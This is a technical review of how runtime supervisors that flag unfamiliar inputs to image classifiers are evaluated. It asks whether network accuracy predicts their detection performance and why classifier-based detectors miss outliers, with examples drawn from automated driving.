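To be compared, supervisors must monitor the same network and have access to the same information about it. The framework then uses four plots. The first shows the distributions of anomaly scores for familiar images and for outliers. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows the share of outliers caught against the share of familiar images rejected, as the threshold varies. The precision-recall curve shows precision, the share of rejected images that are outliers, against recall, the share of outliers caught. The risk-coverage curve shows how often the system errs on the inputs it accepts.

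Seven metrics summarise these plots. The last column gives results for the softmax baseline on VGG16, an image classifier with 91.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The outliers come from Tiny ImageNet.

| Metric | Meaning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | Area under the ROC curve | 0.857 |
| AUPRC | Area under the precision-recall curve | 0.836 |
| TPR05 | Share of outliers caught when 5% of familiar images are rejected | 28.4% |
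| P95 | Precision when 95% of outliers are caught | 62.3% |
| FNR95 | Share of outliers let through when 95% of familiar images are rejected | 0.2% |
| CBPL | Coverage at which the system regains the network's original accuracy | 22.6% |
| CBFAD | Coverage at which the supervisor has caught every outlier | 0% |

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen outlier gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen familiar input. Suppose three outliers score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, and three familiar images score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The outlier has the higher score in seven of the nine possible pairs, so AUROC is 0.78. Random scoring would give 0.5 on average, and AUROC reaches 1 when every outlier scores higher than every familiar input.

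Despite an AUROC of 0.857, the supervisor caught fewer than a third of the outliers at a 5% false-alarm rate. The risk-coverage curve showed that the network made errors even on the images with the lowest anomaly scores. The task was difficult partly because Tiny ImageNet contains some of the same kinds of animals and vehicles as CIFAR-10.

On the simulated motorway, the variational autoencoder reached an AUROC of 1 whether the outliers were fog or city streets. The city scores were closer than the fog scores to those of familiar images, which left less margin for error. CBFAD was 50% for fog and 62% for city streets. With perfect separation, CBFAD equals the share of familiar images in the test, so the city figure was higher because that test had a smaller share of outliers, not because the city was easier to detect.

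In a 2021 study of four networks, Henriksson and colleagues kept AUROC and CBPL and added two metrics. FPR95 is the share of familiar inputs that the supervisor rejects when its threshold is set to catch 95% of outliers. Cov10 is the coverage at a 10% error rate.

Papers define FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, in two ways. Henriksson and colleagues treat the outlier as the positive, while Liang and colleagues and Lee and colleagues treat the familiar input as the positive. Under the second definition, FPR95 is the share of outliers that the supervisor accepts when it accepts 95% of familiar inputs. Liang and colleagues' best-known result, a fall from 34.7% to 4.3% with ODIN, uses this definition. AUROC is the same under both definitions, provided that the direction of the score is reversed when the positive class is switched.

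### Risk and coverage

AUROC and FPR95 measure how well a supervisor separates two groups of inputs, but not how often the supervised system is right. The risk-coverage curve, which *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) credits to work published by El-Yaniv and colleagues in 2010, combines the performance of the network and the supervisor. It plots two quantities for every threshold:

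coverage = accepted inputs / all inputs

selective risk = errors among accepted inputs / accepted inputs

The 2019 framework counts every accepted outlier as an error, because none of the network's classes is correct for it. Suppose a tester mixes 10,000 familiar images with 10,000 outliers, and the network classifies 95% of the familiar ones correctly. Without a supervisor, the system gets 9,500 of the 20,000 images right, an accuracy of 47.5%. A supervisor that rejected only the outliers, and all of them, would raise accuracy on the accepted images to 95% while accepting half of all images (50% coverage).

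This makes 50% the natural reference point for CBPL. It is also the maximum under the 2019 rule, because the network classifies only 9,500 images correctly, so the system can't accept more than 10,000 images and still be 95% accurate. A supervisor that also rejects misclassified familiar images can still reach 50% if it accepts a few outliers.

Henriksson and colleagues interpret a coverage above 50% as a sign that the supervisor has also rejected misclassified images, and they report CBPL values of up to 52.9%. Their Cov10 values reach 57.0%, but even a perfect network could reach only 55.6% on such a mixture. They must have counted some accepted outliers as correct or otherwise departed from the 2019 rule, so small differences above 50% are hard to interpret.

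Cov10 was introduced because CBPL sets a stricter target for a more accurate network. The next table compares two networks on the same kind of mixture. In both cases, the supervisor accepts every correctly classified familiar image and half of the misclassified ones.

| | 95% accurate network | 86% accurate network |
|---|---|---|
| Correct familiar images accepted | 9,500 | 8,600 |
| Misclassified familiar images accepted | 250 | 700 |
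| Outliers it can accept at its original accuracy | 250 | 700 |
| CBPL | 50% | 50% |
| Outliers it can accept at a 10% error rate | 805 | 255 |
| Cov10 | 52.8% | 47.8% |

The weaker network gets the same CBPL even if its supervisor misses nearly three times as many outliers. When both networks have the same error target, the more accurate one has higher coverage.

### When outliers are rare

Half of the images in these tests are outliers, but on the road outliers may be rare. In the 2021 study, one of the better combinations was ODIN on a network called DenseNet-121, with house numbers as the outliers. It caught 95% of them while rejecting 10.37% of familiar images. Suppose a car has a supervisor that catches 95% of outliers and rejects 10% of familiar frames, and that one camera frame in 1,000 is an outlier. In a million frames:

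| | Frames | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Outliers | 1,000 | 950 |
| Familiar | 999,000 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 100,850 |

Only 950 of the 100,850 alarms are real, a precision of about 0.9%. In a test with equal numbers of outliers and familiar frames, the same supervisor would have a precision of about 90%. At 30 frames a second, it would raise about three alarms every second, nearly all of them false. For half of the alarms to be real, the supervisor would have to reject fewer than one familiar frame in 1,000 while still catching 95% of outliers.

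AUROC and FPR95 don't depend on how common outliers are. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore also report the area under the precision-recall curve, and Weiss and Tonella prefer a closely related metric, average precision, to AUROC. Both of these metrics depend on the proportion of outliers, so a test with 50% outliers will give a misleading precision for a road where they make up 0.1%.

A system could wait for several alarms in a row before it reacts. That would delay its response to real outliers, and consecutive frames look so alike that a false alarm on one may well recur on the next.

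### Scoring the network and supervisor together

Weiss and Tonella object to testing the network and the supervisor separately. The system never uses the network's output on a rejected input, so it makes no sense to count that output for or against the network. They propose supervised accuracy, the accuracy on accepted inputs, which is 1 minus the selective risk. Since a supervisor could raise it by rejecting nearly everything, they report it together with the acceptance rate, which is the same as coverage. Their S₁ score is the harmonic mean of the two:

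S₁ = 2 × supervised accuracy × acceptance rate / (supervised accuracy + acceptance rate)

One experiment tested a digit classifier on corrupted images, using the softmax baseline as its supervisor. The threshold came from ordinary validation images, as described above.

| Allowed false alarms on ordinary images | Supervised accuracy | Acceptance rate | S₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No supervisor | 74% | 100% | – |
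| 1% | 84% | 82% | 0.83 |
| 10% | 96% | 48% | 0.64 |

The stricter threshold removed most of the errors but sent more than half the images to the fallback. S₁ weights accuracy and acceptance equally, so it is higher for the looser threshold. A safety engineer might well prefer the stricter one, and Weiss and Tonella provide a version of the score with adjustable weights.

Supervised accuracy depends on the chosen threshold. Researchers often compare supervisors across all thresholds with the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which averages the selective risk over all levels of coverage. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) shows that AURC gives too much weight to errors with very low anomaly scores. The system still accepts these errors at low coverage, when it accepts so few inputs that a single error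 makes up a large share of them.

If a system makes one error on 20 inputs and that error has the lowest anomaly score, the selective risk is 100% when the system accepts one input, 50% when it accepts two, and so on down to 5% when it accepts all 20. The average is 18.0%. If the error has the tenth-lowest score instead, the average is 3.8%.

Traub and colleagues replace selective risk with generalised risk, which divides by all inputs instead of only the accepted ones:

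generalised risk = errors among accepted inputs / all inputs

The area under this curve (AUGRC) is the rate of undetected errors, averaged over all levels of coverage. In the example, it is 0.050 when the error ranks first and 0.028 when it ranks tenth. A confident error still counts for more, but by a factor of about two instead of nearly five. When each prediction is simply right or wrong, the metric has an exact formula:

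AUGRC = (1 − AUROC_f) × a × (1 − a) + ½ (1 − a)²

Here a is the network's accuracy, and AUROC_f is the probability that a random wrong prediction gets a higher anomaly score than a random right one. With 95% accuracy and an AUROC_f of 0.9, AUGRC is 0.006. Raising either accuracy or AUROC_f always lowers AUGRC, but does not always lower AURC.

The choice of metric affected which methods ranked highest. Traub and colleagues ranked 13 scoring methods on six datasets, and the top three changed on five of them when they used AUGRC. On CIFAR-10, AURC placed one method above another that was more accurate and better at ranking its errors. The more accurate method made 446 errors, but a few confident errors on ambiguous or wrongly labelled images accounted for much of the difference in score. Traub and colleagues still consider selective risk useful for a deployed system with a fixed threshold, because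 it gives the chance that an accepted prediction is wrong.

All these metrics assume that the supervisor has one score and one threshold. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) argue that one score can't reject outliers and likely mistakes on familiar inputs equally well. They use a separate score and threshold for each task, and accept an input only if it passes both tests. Their DS-F1 metric measures the best balance that any pair of thresholds achieves between accepting mostly correct predictions and accepting as many of the correctly classified familiar inputs as possible.

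Two scores can't do worse than one on this metric, because the search can always set one threshold so low that it rejects nothing. Li and colleagues therefore also chose the thresholds on one set of outliers and tested them on another. The two scores together then reached 26.0 out of 100, compared with 24.4 and 24.9 separately. When they chose the thresholds on the test data, the combined result rose to 31.9, so most of the possible gain depended on knowing the outliers in advance.

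## Does a more accurate network make its supervisor better?

A more accurate network does not always make its supervisor better, so developers cannot rely on accuracy alone when choosing a network. Most supervisors compute their anomaly scores from the network's own outputs or features, so improving the network might also improve the supervisor. In the experiments, detection usually improves as a poor network becomes a decent one. Among good networks, however, accuracy predicts detection only weakly, and some of the training methods that give the highest accuracy make detection worse.

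### Supervisors during training

Henriksson and colleagues first studied the question in work presented in 2019. They trained two image classifiers, VGG16 and DenseNet, on CIFAR-10 for 300 epochs (passes through the training data). They trained each network three separate times, once plainly, once with data augmentation, and once with augmentation and a learning rate (the size of the adjustments to the weights) that changed after 100 and 200 epochs. They saved the weights every ten epochs and tested two supervisors, the softmax baseline and OpenMax, on each saved version. The outliers were Tiny ImageNet photographs.

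The table shows the most accurate version from each run. The last column gives the share of outliers that the softmax baseline lets through when it rejects 95% of familiar images.

| Network and training | Accuracy | AUROC, softmax baseline | AUROC, OpenMax | Outliers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, plain | 86.1% | 0.805 | 0.808 | 0.45% |
| VGG16, augmentation | 91.2% | 0.845 | 0.853 | 0.15% |
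| VGG16, augmentation and changing learning rate | 92.0% | 0.814 | 0.840 | 1.05% |
| DenseNet, plain | 89.8% | 0.824 | 0.833 | 0.15% |
| DenseNet, augmentation | 93.1% | 0.848 | 0.856 | 0.24% |
| DenseNet, augmentation and changing learning rate | 94.6% | 0.875 | 0.860 | 0.49% |

In the paper, the values in the last column appear under the heading for precision. Precision in this test could not fall below 49%, so two of the paper's headings must be swapped.

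Across all the saved versions, AUROC rose almost linearly with accuracy. Henriksson and colleagues conclude that methods which help a network generalise also help its supervisor. VGG16's last run is an exception they don't discuss. Its accuracy was 0.75 percentage points higher than with augmentation alone, but AUROC was lower with both supervisors.

The most accurate versions also missed more outliers when the supervisor was set to reject 95% of the CIFAR-10 images, which are the familiar ones. For DenseNet, the number missed rose from 15 in 10,000 to 49. This setting would be unusable in practice, but it identifies the outliers that the supervisor scores as more familiar than 95% of the real CIFAR-10 images. The 34 extra misses have little effect on AUROC, lowering it by 0.0034 at most. Henriksson and colleagues suggest that a low miss rate probably matters more than a high AUROC in a safety-critical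 application.

They give two reasons for the extra misses. Late in training, the networks fitted the training images ever more closely and became overconfident on images they had never seen. Tiny ImageNet and CIFAR-10 also share some kinds of object. If a network correctly and confidently labels a Tiny ImageNet cat as a cat, the test still counts a missed outlier. Some of the increase may therefore come from better recognition rather than worse supervision.

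Versions with similar accuracy also differed by up to five percentage points in CBPL, the coverage at which the system regained its original accuracy. OpenMax's settings could account for some of this difference, since the researchers tried 1,000 combinations on one saved version and used the best combination for all the others.

### Equal accuracy, unequal detection

The 2021 study was larger. Henriksson and colleagues trained VGG16, DenseNet-121 and two Wide ResNets, WRN-28 and WRN-40, for 200 epochs with identical settings. They kept 21 versions of each network, one from every tenth epoch plus the most accurate one. They also added a third supervisor, ODIN, and further sets of outliers made up of house numbers and random noise.

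AUROC again rose with accuracy on Tiny ImageNet. On house numbers, only the lowest scores rose steadily, while the rest varied widely. On noise, AUROC showed no clear pattern, and most of the scatter must come from the networks and supervisors. The researchers suggest that the noise results may be scattered because they generated new noise images for each test, but with 10,000 images in each set, a fresh sample should change AUROC by less than 0.01.

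Among networks whose accuracy differed by less than 0.1 percentage points, supervisor AUROC differed by up to 0.10 on Tiny ImageNet and up to 0.20 on house numbers. Among networks with more than 95% accuracy, FPR95 (the share of familiar images rejected when the supervisor catches 95% of outliers) ranged from 45% to 72%.

Poor settings can't fully explain the variation, because the softmax baseline has no settings and its results also varied. However, the comparison includes networks of different designs, so it doesn't show that tiny changes to one network's weights can change AUROC by 0.20. Henriksson and colleagues note that some of the variation seemed to be related to the choice of network.

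The next table gives AUROC for the most accurate version of each network, first with the softmax baseline and then with ODIN.

| Network | Tiny ImageNet | House numbers | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.849 / 0.865 | 0.893 / 0.882 | 0.330 / 0.055 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.867 / 0.874 | 0.953 / 0.972 | 0.990 / 0.955 |
| WRN-28 | 0.876 / 0.891 | 0.888 / 0.835 | 0.977 / 0.998 |
| WRN-40 | 0.865 / 0.878 | 0.895 / 0.894 | 0.838 / 0.835 |

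Both Wide ResNets were slightly more accurate than DenseNet-121, but DenseNet-121 worked best with the supervisors overall.

### Worse than chance on noise

All three supervisors did worse than chance at detecting random noise with VGG16, though noise should be the easiest kind of outlier to detect because it looks nothing like a photograph. The AUROC was 0.330 with the softmax baseline, 0.060 with OpenMax and 0.055 with ODIN. An AUROC of 0.055 means that ODIN scored a noise image as less anomalous than a real CIFAR-10 image in about 94% of pairs. To catch 95% of the noise, ODIN would have had to reject 99.8% of the real images.

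Henriksson and colleagues explain that the noise produced larger responses in VGG16 than the training images did. They drew each pixel value from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a much wider spread than in a photograph. Large responses raise a network's confidence, even when the image shows nothing, because they widen the gaps between its raw scores. For example, two classes with scores of 2 and 0 give a confidence of 88%, and tripling both scores raises it to 99.8%.

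This may also be why ODIN did worse than the softmax baseline. ODIN relies mainly on how far the top raw score exceeds the others, and that gap can keep growing after ordinary softmax confidence is close to 100%.

A developer who knew about the problem could reverse the score, so that high confidence counted as a warning. But ODIN's AUROC on house numbers would then drop from 0.882 to 0.118.

VGG16 did not have this problem earlier in training, when its accuracy was between 85% and 92%. The problem appeared as accuracy rose further. Henriksson and colleagues take this as a sign that overfitting harms the supervisor as well as the network.

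There is little evidence for that reading. Both studies trained each network only once with each method. Versions saved ten epochs apart in the same run are closely related, so 21 of them are much weaker evidence than 21 networks trained separately. The learning rate also fell at set points in the 2021 runs, and overfitting followed, which makes it hard to separate the effects of overfitting, smaller steps and longer training. Repeating the runs with different random seeds would show whether VGG16 fails on noise consistently or only in this run.

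The supervisors' settings are another weakness. In 2021 the researchers chose one setting of ODIN and one of OpenMax for each network, by average AUROC on the same outliers they used for testing, although elsewhere the paper describes a single search per method. Tuning this way would inflate the results for the version they tuned on and could understate those for other versions. Finally, CIFAR-10 images measure only 32 by 32 pixels and show ten classes, so they are very different from what a car's camera records.

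### Evidence that accuracy helps

*Open-Set Recognition* (Vaze, Han and colleagues, 2021) makes the best-known case for a positive link between a network's accuracy and its supervisor's performance. In open-set recognition, researchers train a network on some of a dataset's classes and test whether it can flag images from the rest.

On six standard benchmarks with small images, the correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.95. But this figure pools datasets that differ in difficulty. Classifying known images and spotting unknown ones are both easy with handwritten digits and hard with Tiny ImageNet. The correlation could therefore be high even if making a network more accurate on a given dataset did not improve detection.

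Vaze and colleagues' ImageNet experiment avoids this problem because it uses the same familiar classes and outliers for every network. The outliers comprise 1,000 "easy" classes that are far in meaning from the ImageNet classes and 1,000 "hard" ones that are close. Across networks of different designs, the correlation was 0.63 on the easy classes and 0.88 on the hard ones. Within the ResNet family, whose networks differ mainly in their number of layers, it was 1.00 and 0.99 respectively.

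They also took the network design commonly used on the small benchmarks and trained it for longer, with stronger augmentation and label smoothing, which trains the network towards slightly less than full confidence in the correct class. They then measured familiarity by the highest raw score instead of the highest softmax value. The table gives AUROC.

| Benchmark | Softmax, as earlier papers reported it | Softmax, improved training | Highest raw score, improved training |
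|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.978 | 0.986 | 0.993 |
| House numbers | 0.886 | 0.960 | 0.971 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.677 | 0.901 | 0.936 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.577 | 0.827 | 0.830 |

With these changes, the simple supervisor beat the best specialised methods on four of the six benchmarks. When Vaze and colleagues gave one of the leading methods the same improved training, its average AUROC was almost identical to the simple supervisor's. They suspect that much of the reported progress in open-set recognition came from more accurate networks rather than better detection methods.

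Their theoretical explanation relies on calibration, which is how closely a network's confidence matches how often it is right. With unlimited data, a network that minimises cross-entropy loss is perfectly calibrated. More accurate networks should be closer to this, so their low confidence should be a better warning. But the argument only covers inputs from the same source as the training data. A network can be perfectly calibrated on those and still be completely confident about everything else.

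Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet*, tested the link on a much larger scale, with 525 publicly available ImageNet classifiers. They took their outliers from ImageNet-21k, a larger collection that contains ImageNet, after removing classes that overlap in meaning with ImageNet's, such as "bear" when ImageNet has "brown bear".

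They then built a separate test for each network:

1. Measure the network's average confidence on 150 images from each outlier class. The higher it is, the harder the class is to detect.
2. Sort the classes from easiest to hardest.
3. Choose 11 groups of 1,000 classes, spread evenly from the easiest to the hardest.
4. Test the supervisor on 50 other images from each class in a group.

Building the test around each network avoids the bias of an older set of outliers, ImageNet-O, whose images were picked to fool one network, ResNet-50. Every other network in the study did better on ImageNet-O than ResNet-50 did. But building the test this way means that two networks are tested on different outliers at the same level of difficulty. Galil and colleagues found that most outlier classes appeared at every level for at least one network, so difficulty depends heavily on the network. Some classes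 were hard for all of them. For example, every network labelled more than half the pictures of viceroy butterflies as monarchs, which look very similar.

With softmax confidence as the supervisor, the rank correlation between accuracy and average AUROC was 0.65. A rank correlation is 1 if the networks rank in the same order on both measures and −1 if the orders are reversed. Among the most accurate fifth of the networks, the correlation fell to between 0.34 and 0.43, depending on the difficulty.

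Another measure, AUROC_f, did better in that top group. It measures how well a network's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones on ordinary ImageNet images. Its rank correlation with outlier detection was only 0.4 to 0.5 across all the networks, but 0.54 to 0.77 among the most accurate fifth. A developer choosing between several accurate networks might therefore learn more from AUROC_f than from accuracy.

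### Same network design, different recipes

These studies compare networks that differ in several ways at once. A larger network may be both more accurate and better at separating outliers without the accuracy being the cause. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, avoided this problem by comparing 56 networks of a single design, ResNet-50, all trained only on ImageNet. The networks differ in their training recipe, the set of choices made in training a network.

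They tested 21 detectors (methods of computing an anomaly score) on eight sets of outliers. The outliers range from "near" (such as objects similar to those in ImageNet) through "far" (such as textures) to "extreme" (such as handwritten digits). A "synthetic" set imitates faults such as sensor failures.

Detection improved with accuracy up to around 76.19%, the accuracy of the original ResNet-50 recipe, and then declined. The rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.38 up to that point and −0.082 beyond it. Over all 56 networks it was 0.04, which on its own would suggest no relationship.

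The value of −0.082 makes the decline look smaller than it is. Krumpl and colleagues seem to have calculated it over every individual result, one for each combination of network, detector and outlier set. This would explain how they could report a correlation of 0.04 as statistically significant, which it could not be with just 56 pairs of numbers. Differences between detectors and between outlier sets add a lot of scatter to the individual results. Using the average AUROC of each of the 26 networks above 76.19% instead gives a rank correlation of about −0.5.

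The table shows some of these averages.

| Training recipe | Accuracy | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest adversarial training | 54.55% | 0.706 |
| Weaker adversarial training | 69.13% | 0.834 |
| AugMix | 77.63% | 0.897 |
| MixUp | 77.55% | 0.841 |
| CutMix | 78.62% | 0.797 |
| timm A1 | 80.14% | 0.847 |
| timm A1h | 80.15% | 0.757 |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.92% | 0.743 |

Adversarial training uses images altered to fool the network. AugMix blends several altered copies of one image. MixUp blends two different images along with their labels, and CutMix pastes part of one image into another and mixes the labels to match. The last three recipes combine several methods to maximise accuracy, and the TorchVision 2 recipe includes both MixUp and CutMix.

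AugMix and MixUp gave nearly the same accuracy, but their average AUROC differed by 0.056. The two timm recipes differed by 0.01 percentage points in accuracy and 0.09 in AUROC. This agrees with what Henriksson and colleagues saw on CIFAR-10. Here the network design was the same, so it can't explain the differences in AUROC.

The recipes also matter more than the accuracy in the declining part. Thirteen of the networks above 76.19% accuracy used augmentation methods other than plain MixUp and CutMix, and all thirteen averaged between 0.864 and 0.897. The ten networks with combined recipes averaged between 0.743 and 0.867. In the rising part, half of the 30 networks came from a series of adversarial training runs, most of which used deliberately altered images. Stronger alterations lowered both accuracy and detection, so the rise comes partly from this one method.

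### Why high-accuracy recipes can harm detection

Krumpl and colleagues examined the features inside four of the networks, trained with the original recipe, MixUp, CutMix and TorchVision 2. The features became more compressed from each recipe to the next, varying less between images and getting smaller overall. The share of features close to zero was more than 100 times as high with TorchVision 2 as with the original recipe.

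The highest raw scores also moved closer together, so the scores for familiar images and outliers overlapped more. The next table gives FPR95 for iNaturalist photographs of plants and animals. The paper does not state whether outliers or familiar images are the positive class. Lower is better in both cases, but the percentages are useful mainly for comparing the recipes.

| Recipe | Highest raw score | ReAct |
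|---|---|---|
| Original | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| MixUp | 57.7% | 40.5% |
| CutMix | 70.9% | 58.5% |
| TorchVision 2 | 77.5% | 88.6% |

ReAct is a detector that clips unusually large features before computing its score. It relies on a pattern in ordinarily trained networks, where outliers produce lower and more uneven features than familiar images do. The newer recipes gradually change this pattern. With the original recipe, ReAct detected outliers much better than the highest raw score did, but with TorchVision 2 it did worse.

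To find out how much each factor mattered, Krumpl and colleagues split the variation in AUROC into parts.

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Type of outlier | 34.2% |
| Combination of network and detector | 21.1% |
| Network alone | 9.7% |
| Detector alone | 7.1% |
| Combination of detector and type of outlier | 5.3% |
| Combination of network and type of outlier | 3.4% |
| Combination of all three | 8.7% |
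| Unexplained | 10.6% |

The pairing of network and detector matters when the best detector depends on the network. Suppose detector A has an AUROC of 0.9 on one network and 0.8 on another, while detector B has 0.8 and 0.9. Both detectors average 0.85, and so do both networks, but choosing the right detector for each network raises AUROC from 0.8 to 0.9. In the experiment, the pairing accounted for more of the variation than the network alone and the detector alone combined. When the near outliers, which were difficult for nearly all the detectors, were left out, the pairing's share rose to about a third.

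### Which detectors hold up

Krumpl and colleagues ranked the 21 detectors on each network and averaged the ranks. SCALE, which rescales a network's features before computing a score, came first with an average rank of 5.2. But its results varied a lot between recipes, and it did best, or nearly best, on the original one. Krumpl and colleagues suspect that the developers of SCALE, ReAct and similar detectors fitted them too closely to ordinarily trained networks, because researchers usually test new methods on such networks.

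GRAM compares the correlations between features, at many layers of the network, with those seen in training. It was steadier, losing only 0.017 AUROC on average compared with the original recipe, and its average rank was 6.5. fDBD, which uses the distance to the boundaries between classes, was also steady and lost 0.022. The softmax baseline was among the lower-ranked detectors.

For networks with heavily modified training, Krumpl and colleagues recommend detectors that use distances or statistics of the features, such as GRAM, KNN (which measures the distance to the nearest training examples) and a version of the Mahalanobis score. However, they tuned the adjustable detectors using known outliers.

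The other large studies also found that the best detector depends on the network. Vaze and colleagues recommend using the highest raw score instead of softmax confidence, but when Galil and colleagues made the switch, most of their networks did worse. The best network in their study, a large vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, improved by 10.6%. ODIN helped most networks but harmed others.

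### How far the results agree

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the range of accuracy each study covers. Partly trained networks, small networks and networks with strong adversarial training tend to have low accuracy and poor detection, so detection rises clearly with accuracy when a study includes them. The trend weakened when Galil and colleagues looked only at the most accurate fifth of networks. Similarly, accuracy on ordinary images can predict the broad trend on shifted data without showing which of two networks with nearly equal scores will do better.

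Network design accounts for more of it. Vaze and colleagues found a near-perfect correlation among ResNets of different sizes, whereas Krumpl and colleagues kept the size fixed. Both results can be true if a larger network improves both accuracy and detection, while a better training recipe for the same network improves only accuracy. Krumpl and colleagues also tested four vision transformers, which were more accurate than the ResNets but no better at detection, though four networks are too few to settle the question.

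Pre-training data may have inflated some of the positive results. The ImageNet outliers in both earlier studies come from the larger ImageNet collection, and some of the networks were pre-trained on that collection. Vaze and colleagues note that the pre-training data for their vision transformer, which did not fit the trend, included the classes that were meant to be unseen. Galil and colleagues report that pre-training on ImageNet-21k improved detection, especially of easy outliers, but this may be partly because the outliers were no longer new to the network. All 56 of the ResNet-50 networks were trained only on ImageNet, so pre-training on the larger collection cannot have inflated their results.

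The findings on the training recipe are harder to reconcile. Label smoothing and stronger augmentation were among the changes that raised detection for Vaze and colleagues, but they are also part of the TorchVision 2 recipe, which produced the lowest average AUROC of any network above 76.19% accuracy. Vaze and colleagues started from a weak network on small benchmarks, whereas the original ResNet-50 was already a good classifier. MixUp and CutMix probably caused much of the drop in detection in the ResNet-50 study, since each lowered it on its own, but neither study tests label smoothing separately.

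A developer therefore needs to test the supervisor again whenever the network changes, even if accuracy stays the same. Henriksson and colleagues add that ODIN and OpenMax may need new settings each time. The new test also has to include several kinds of outlier. With ODIN, for example, WRN-28 was the best of their four networks at detecting random noise and the worst at detecting house numbers.

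## Do supervisors detect the inputs on which the network will fail?

Most tests of supervisors measure how well they reject inputs from a different source than the training data. But a car needs its supervisor to stop it acting on wrong outputs, especially those that could hurt someone. Researchers often treat these targets as one, although a network can be right on an input from a different source and wrong on one from the same source, and not every wrong output is dangerous.

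| Image | From another source? | Does the network get it wrong? | Would an error be dangerous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian on the far pavement in snow, which the training data lacked; the network detects the person | Yes | No | No |
| Pedestrian on the far pavement on an ordinary clear day; the network misses the person | No | Yes | No |
| Pedestrian five metres ahead on an ordinary clear day; the network detects the person | No | No | Yes |

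Rejecting the first or third image gains nothing, because the network's output was correct for both, and accepting the second does no harm. The supervisor has to catch inputs for which the last two answers are both yes, whether or not those inputs look unfamiliar.

### Why a classifier may not register an outlier

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) argues that supervisors built on a classifier are unsuited even to the first target, because a classifier only has to learn what separates its own classes. Li and colleagues trained a classifier to 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10 pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks. It never had to tell cats from dogs, so its features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats. The Mahalanobis score detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

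Li and colleagues tested how well a network's features separate familiar images from outliers, using four ImageNet classifiers and three sets of outliers. For each combination, they trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, to use those features to tell the two apart. The oracle had seen examples of the outliers, which a real supervisor would not have, but it still confused many of the harder ones with familiar images. They conclude that no supervisor relying on those features could tell them apart. This confusion decreased only slowly as networks got larger. Even with a very large vision transformer pre-trained on internet-scale data, the oracle's AUROC on the hardest set was below 0.95.

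That shortfall is only an estimate, because the oracle is limited to a flat boundary through the features of one late layer. A supervisor that uses a curved boundary or several layers might do better.

A second problem is that the Mahalanobis score uses all of the network's hundreds or more features, although only a few separate a given kind of outlier from familiar images. When Li and colleagues used the outliers to choose the most useful 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions among the features, AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the choice did not carry over to other kinds of outlier. With one vision transformer, the directions that worked best for outliers resembling ImageNet objects made textures and wild plants and animals harder to detect.

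Supervisors that use the network's confidence have a different weakness, because confidence measures how strongly the network favours one label and can be low even for a familiar image. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so more than one label is correct and confidence is low. Softmax confidence and similar scores separated these photographs from true outliers with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Conversely, confidence was as high for pictures of striped textures as for familiar images. Across 14 networks, supervisors using such scores accepted more than 60% of outliers on average when set to accept 95% of familiar images.

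Li and colleagues also tested the usual remedies.

| Remedy | Result |
|---|---|
| Combining feature distance with confidence | Helped on some networks and outliers, with no consistent gain |
| Training the network to be unsure about sample outliers | Improved detection of most new classes, but cut accuracy on altered familiar images by over 10% |
| Adding an "anything else" class | Worked only for outliers similar to the examples used in training |
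| Measuring uncertainty about the network's weights | Became less useful as the training data grew |
| Larger networks and more pre-training | Helped, but slowly |

In the third test, the network learned to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It then handled bottles and cans well, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

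Modelling the familiar data directly, without a classifier, is also not enough to identify outliers. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an input x is an outlier depends on the ratio p(x | outlier) / p(x | familiar), and a model of familiar data gives only the denominator. Li and colleagues give an example in which familiar values come from a bell curve centred on 0 and outliers from one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar data treats values far from 0 in either direction as suspicious, which gives an AUROC of 0.86. A badly wrong model, centred far below 0, treats only high values as suspicious and reaches 0.92. Which model detects outliers better depends on where the outliers lie, which can't be learned from the familiar data.

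### What the argument rules out

If Li and colleagues are right, good results on one set of outliers do not show that a supervisor will detect another, and no anomaly score can recover a difference that the network's features do not contain. But these limits are specific to a given network. Training a network on dogs as well as cats would encourage it to learn features that separate them.

Part of the criticism also applies only to the first target, finding outliers. Low confidence on a photograph of several objects is a false alarm for that purpose, but a useful warning if the network is more likely to mislabel such photographs. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a language model was trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Flagging low-confidence inputs missed over 95% of the examples from a second dataset, SNLI. But SNLI uses the same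 three labels, so the model may have labelled many of these examples correctly, and a supervisor would have been right to accept those. A supervisor that misses the dogs, however, also fails at the second target, predicting the network's errors, because a network that can answer only "aeroplane", "cat" or "truck" is wrong about every dog.

Supervisors can still be useful without a guarantee. A supervisor that catches half of a network's failures keeps those failures from reaching the rest of the system, provided that the fallback is safe and false alarms are tolerable. However, *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) points out that developers can measure a supervisor's false-alarm rate and compare supervisors on datasets, but cannot measure an absolute detection rate, because they have no representative sample of everything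 outside the intended use.

Simple checks can be easier to quantify. In an example from the same paper, developers estimate that half of all out-of-scope uses of a system built for Germany would occur outside the country. If a location check catches 99% of those, it catches at least 49.5% of all out-of-scope uses. The accuracy of this result depends on the estimate of one half, which engineers can examine and dispute.

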